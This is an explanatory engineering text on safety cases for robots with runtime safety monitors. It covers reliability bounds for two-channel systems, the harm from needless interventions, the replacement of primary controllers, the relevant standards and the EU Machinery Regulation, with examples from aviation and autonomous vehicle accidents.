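| Claim | Evidence | Usual weak link |
|---|---|---|
| The limits cover the hazards | A list of hazards, accident records, review by outsiders | A hazard that nobody thought of |
| The monitor detects every approach to a limit in time | Proof of the calculation, measured sensor errors and delays, injected faults | A person or object that the sensors miss |
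| The fallback reaches a safe state | Simulations from every kind of starting state, brake tests with the heaviest load | A place where stopping is dangerous |
| Nothing bypasses the monitor | Wiring diagrams, motor commands sent from every other component | A maintenance tool or a later update |
| The assumptions hold where the robot works | Measurements of grip, slopes and radio coverage at the site | A change at the site after the survey |

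The robot may be unsafe if any one of the five claims is false, so the doubts about them add up. If an assessor is 99% confident in each claim, the chance that all five are true is at least 95%, whether or not the claims are independent. At 95% confidence in each, it could be as low as 75%. A machine-checked proof of the stopping calculation strengthens only the claim about detection, and extra effort is often better spent on the other claims.

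Different claims failed in the accidents described earlier. The A330's computers accepted false sensor readings, Cruise's fallback moved a taxi with a person underneath it, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's own braking system.

The safety case also covers only the stated use. Suppose a company has shown that its rover stops in time on a flat, dry warehouse floor, and a customer then sends it down a loading ramp. The monitor still works as designed, but its stopping calculation is based on stronger braking than the ramp allows. The rover can check some assumptions itself, for example by measuring its tilt and slowing down when the floor is no longer level. Others, such as the absence of children, depend on the people who run the site.

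### Why the failure chances cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the primary controller mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000, and the monitor also fails in one in 1,000. Both will fail together in one in a million only if their failures are independent. They usually are not, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Littlewood and Rushby explain that if one program fails, the situation is probably hard for any program, so the other is more likely to fail too.

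For example, suppose that 1% of dangerous situations are hard, that each program fails in a tenth of those, and that neither ever fails in the rest. Each program then fails in one in 1,000 dangerous situations. If their failures within the hard situations are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of them. Both therefore fail in 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, of all dangerous situations, which is a hundred times more often than the one in a million given by multiplying their overall failure rates.

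In general, the chance that two programs both fail is the product of their individual chances of failure plus a covariance, which measures how strongly they tend to fail in the same situations. Assessors can seldom measure this covariance. Without it, they cannot calculate how much safer two programs are than one, though the difference may be large.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplication is valid. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the assessors required it to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, or occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The backup system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut the reactor down.

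The main system, channel A, is too complex for anyone to claim that it has no faults, but the backup, channel B, is simple enough that it might have none. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never violate the critical safety requirements. They distinguish this from correctness because a correct program matches its written specification, which may itself be wrong.

Let pA be the chance that A fails on a given demand, and pB the chance that B is not perfect. A either fails on that demand or doesn't, and B is either perfect or not, so there are four possibilities.

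| Channel A on this demand | Channel B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Perfect | Safe |
| Works | Not perfect | Safe |
| Fails | Perfect | Safe |
| Fails | Not perfect | Assume the system fails |

The last row is deliberately pessimistic. An imperfect B might still work on most demands, but the calculation assumes that it fails whenever A does. The chance of system failure is therefore no greater than the chance that A fails and B is not perfect.

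Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about the whole program and does not change from one demand to the next. Learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore reveals nothing about whether this demand is a hard one for A. For known values of pA and pB, the two events are independent, and

chance of system failure ≤ pA × pB.

If pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. A backup with a 99% chance of being perfect therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the backup in the earlier example, which worked 99.9% of the time but tended to fail on the same hard cases as the other channel.

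A given program either has a fault or does not, so to make sense of its chance of perfection, Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same task with the same methods. The share of these programs with a fault is pB. Formal proof and careful analysis can lower an assessor's estimate of pB. A single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and the channel then has to be replaced.

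Engineers cannot make this claim for a monitor that relies on a neural network to detect people, because the network is certain to miss somebody eventually. pB is then 1, so the bound is pA, the same as it would be without the monitor. They can still make the claim for the stopping calculation, but they have to count the network's errors separately.

### Uncertainty about the two numbers

Assessors can only estimate pA and pB from the evidence, and a doubt that affects both estimates can make their product too optimistic. For example, an assessor might think there is an even chance that the developers misunderstood the task.

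| | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|
| They understood it | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0000004 |
| They misunderstood it | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0000324 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000164 |

The averages are the same as before, one in 1,000 and one in 100, but the expected failure chance is now about one in 61,000 instead of one in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with such shared doubts by adding a number C, the chance that something undermines both channels at once. They assume that the system then fails with certainty. The bound becomes

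C + (1 − C) × pA × pB,

where pA and pB are now the assessor's estimates for the case in which no shared fault exists. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which matches a limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about common causes. With the same pA and pB as before, the result is about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

Half of the total comes from C, so a better backup helps only a little. In Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, cutting the backup's chance of imperfection from one in 100 to one in 1,000 lowers the total only to about one in 91,000. For a robot, giving the monitor its own sensor may therefore be more useful than proving more about its code.

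Littlewood and his colleague Andrey Povyakalo later found a rule that avoids estimating how the doubts are related, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below one in 1,000 and 90% confident that pB is below one in 100, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. The rule puts no upper limit on the failure rate in the remaining 15%, so it does not give an overall chance of failure.

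Perfection is also hard to demonstrate by testing. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, note that a long run without failures may mean that a program is perfect or merely that it fails very rarely. With the most pessimistic starting beliefs, even an endless run of successes would not make perfection more likely. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure chance no greater than some small number ε. The bound becomes

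ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB,

where pB is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect.

A reactor protection system that faced two demands a year for 50 years would have a 99% chance of handling all 100 if ε were one in 10,000. With the same pA and pB, the bound would be only about one in 9,200, because ε dominates it. If ε were one in a million, the bound would be one in 91,000. Evidence for a larger ε is easier to collect but supports a weaker claim.

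### When stepping in does harm

A reactor's protection system acts only when something has gone wrong, whereas a robot's primary controller acts all the time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend their result to monitored systems by replacing pA with FA, the rate at which the primary controller would violate a safety requirement. They also include the harm from needless interventions:

risk per hour ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB × PB2).

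- c1 is the cost of a violation that the monitor misses, and c2 the cost of a needless intervention.
- M1 and M2 are the rates at which parts shared by the controller and the monitor, such as sensors, cause each kind of failure.
- PB1 is the chance that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss violations, and PB2 the chance that it has one that causes needless interventions.
- FB is the rate of needless interventions if it does have such a fault.

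Suppose a collision costs $1 million and the primary controller alone would cause one every 1,000 hours, so the risk without a monitor is $1,000 an hour. With PB1 at one in 1,000 and M1 at one in 10 million hours, the monitor reduces this to $1.10. Suppose the monitor also causes two needless stops every 1,000 hours. In a warehouse, where each stop costs $100 in lost time, they add 20 cents an hour. On a route with many road crossings, where a stop might cost $100,000 on average, they add $200. If the average cost of a stop were above about $500,000, the robot would be safer without the monitor.

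On 12 May 1997, a needless intervention by monitoring software endangered American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300. The software treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft was stalling repeatedly and rolling that fast, so the software reset the connection, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The software did what its designers had specified, so a more thorough proof of its code would not have helped.

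Designers can also cause harm by suppressing alarms. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them still counted as healthy, although it could no longer send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms.

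They recommend taking a monitor's limits from the assurance case, not from the detailed requirements of the software it monitors. In the A340, a monitor that checked whether the fuel was distributed properly between the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier, probably with few false alarms. Similarly, a rover's monitor should check the distance to obstacles, not just whether the navigation software is sending well-formed messages.

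The formula covers only the decision to intervene and assumes that something else then makes the system safe. The safety argument for a robot therefore also needs evidence about the fallback.

### Replacing the primary controller

One of the main attractions of external enforcement is that engineers can update the primary controller without repeating the safety argument. Wan and colleagues' set-wise certification allows this, and its bound on the chance of a violation holds even if someone swaps the controller mid-run.

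However, such a bound has to assume the worst possible controller, one that does something dangerous whenever the monitor would fail to catch it. Littlewood and Rushby's bound also depends on how often the controller does something dangerous, so it can be much lower when that is rare, but it rises when a worse controller takes over.

In the table, the monitor has a one in 10,000 chance of a fault that makes it miss violations, and the fallback fails once in 100,000 activations. The figures leave out shared faults and needless stops.

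| The primary controller would break a limit | Violations per 100 million hours from a faulty monitor | From a failed fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 hours | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Once in 100 hours | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Once an hour | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

The best controller roughly meets the target of one serious injury per 100 million hours, even if every violation injures somebody. The worst controller, with the same monitor and fallback, exceeds that rate by a factor of about 11,000.

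These averages also don't show how the risk is distributed. All the robots in a fleet run the same monitor, so either all of them have the fault or none do. If the fault exists and the monitor misses every violation, 1,000 robots will have one violation about every 10 hours with the best controller and 1,000 an hour with the worst. The best controller therefore gives the company far more time to notice the problem and stop the fleet.

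A new controller can also weaken other parts of the assurance case. Unlike the old controller, it may share a software library with the monitor or drive the robot up ramps.

Some confidence in the primary controller is therefore still necessary, as Hobbs and colleagues warn. According to Littlewood and Rushby, an aviation guideline applies the same principle, suggesting that a system needing Level A assurance, the highest level, can combine a Level A monitor with a Level C primary channel. Level C is still demanding, since Rushby counts 57 verification objectives for Level C software and 66 for Level A. Rushby associates Level C with a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours and Level A with one per billion hours. A monitor with a one in 10,000 chance of imperfection would be just good enough to make up the difference.

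A company that changes the controller can keep its proofs about the monitor and the fallback, but it should set a maximum rate of necessary interventions and test each new controller against it. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller would break a limit less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a necessary intervention, or 30 hours for a fleet of 1,000 robots. The monitor makes this testing practical, because without it the tests would have to show the whole target of less than one break in 100 million hours, which would take the same fleet about 34 years.

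### What the standards ask

ASTM F3269, which covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft, is the most directly relevant standard. The maker of a ground robot can borrow the structure in its 2021 edition, but that edition gives no limits for driving among pedestrians.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires an assurance case and lists the subjects the case must address, but it does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. A company could use a monitor to support its claims, but would have to explain why the monitor is adequate.

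ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, relies more on specific requirements. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation. The 2025 edition specifies the required safety functions in more detail and incorporates previously separate guidance on robots that share a workspace with people.

Rushby observes that following a fixed set of requirements works well in fields that change slowly, while an assurance case may suit new designs better. A factory arm steered by a language model probably needs both. ISO 10218 would cover its emergency stop and speed limits, and an assurance case would cover the limits on the commands the model may send it. All three standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires them.

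### European law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most factory and warehouse robots but excludes cars, aircraft, many household appliances and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

Several of its requirements amount to external enforcement.

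| Requirement | Consequence for a robot with a monitor |
|---|---|
| A control system with "self-evolving" behaviour must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space | Something has to enforce the limits whatever the system learns |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning | The primary controller must not be able to relax the monitor's limits |
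| An autonomous mobile machine must work in a protected enclosure, detect people, animals and other obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk | A robot outside an enclosure needs reliable detection |
| The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives an order | The supervisor cannot override the monitor |
| The machine must be able to record safety-related software decisions, and the data must be kept for a year | The records can show how often the monitor intervened |

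The wording about self-evolving behaviour may not cover a neural network that stops learning before sale, but the general requirement that errors in a control system's logic must not create hazards still applies.

If an autonomous mobile machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must alert the supervisor to danger, and it must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. A warehouse robot that loses contact with its supervisor would therefore probably have to stop, even if it could continue safely.

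The supervisor may give these orders only while they can see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras. Read literally, this would also prevent a remote stop when the video fails, which the drafters probably did not intend. A robot that stops by itself when the video fails avoids the problem. Under the same regulation, emergency stops must back up other protection, not replace it, and designers should avoid monitoring jobs that require long periods of concentration.

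Replacing the primary controller can also have legal consequences. A digital change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain additional protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A planned update that stays within the monitor's existing limits would probably not count, but an update that lets a customer's robot drive faster and requires a new obstacle detector might.

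The European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those adopted under the AI Act to show that they meet the requirements.

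EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should in principle no longer need two separate assessments for a machine with an AI safety component, such as a vision system that detects people. It adds that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The new AI requirements may not apply until about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation does, so a company designing a robot now has to base its assurance case on the general requirements and expect to add to it later.
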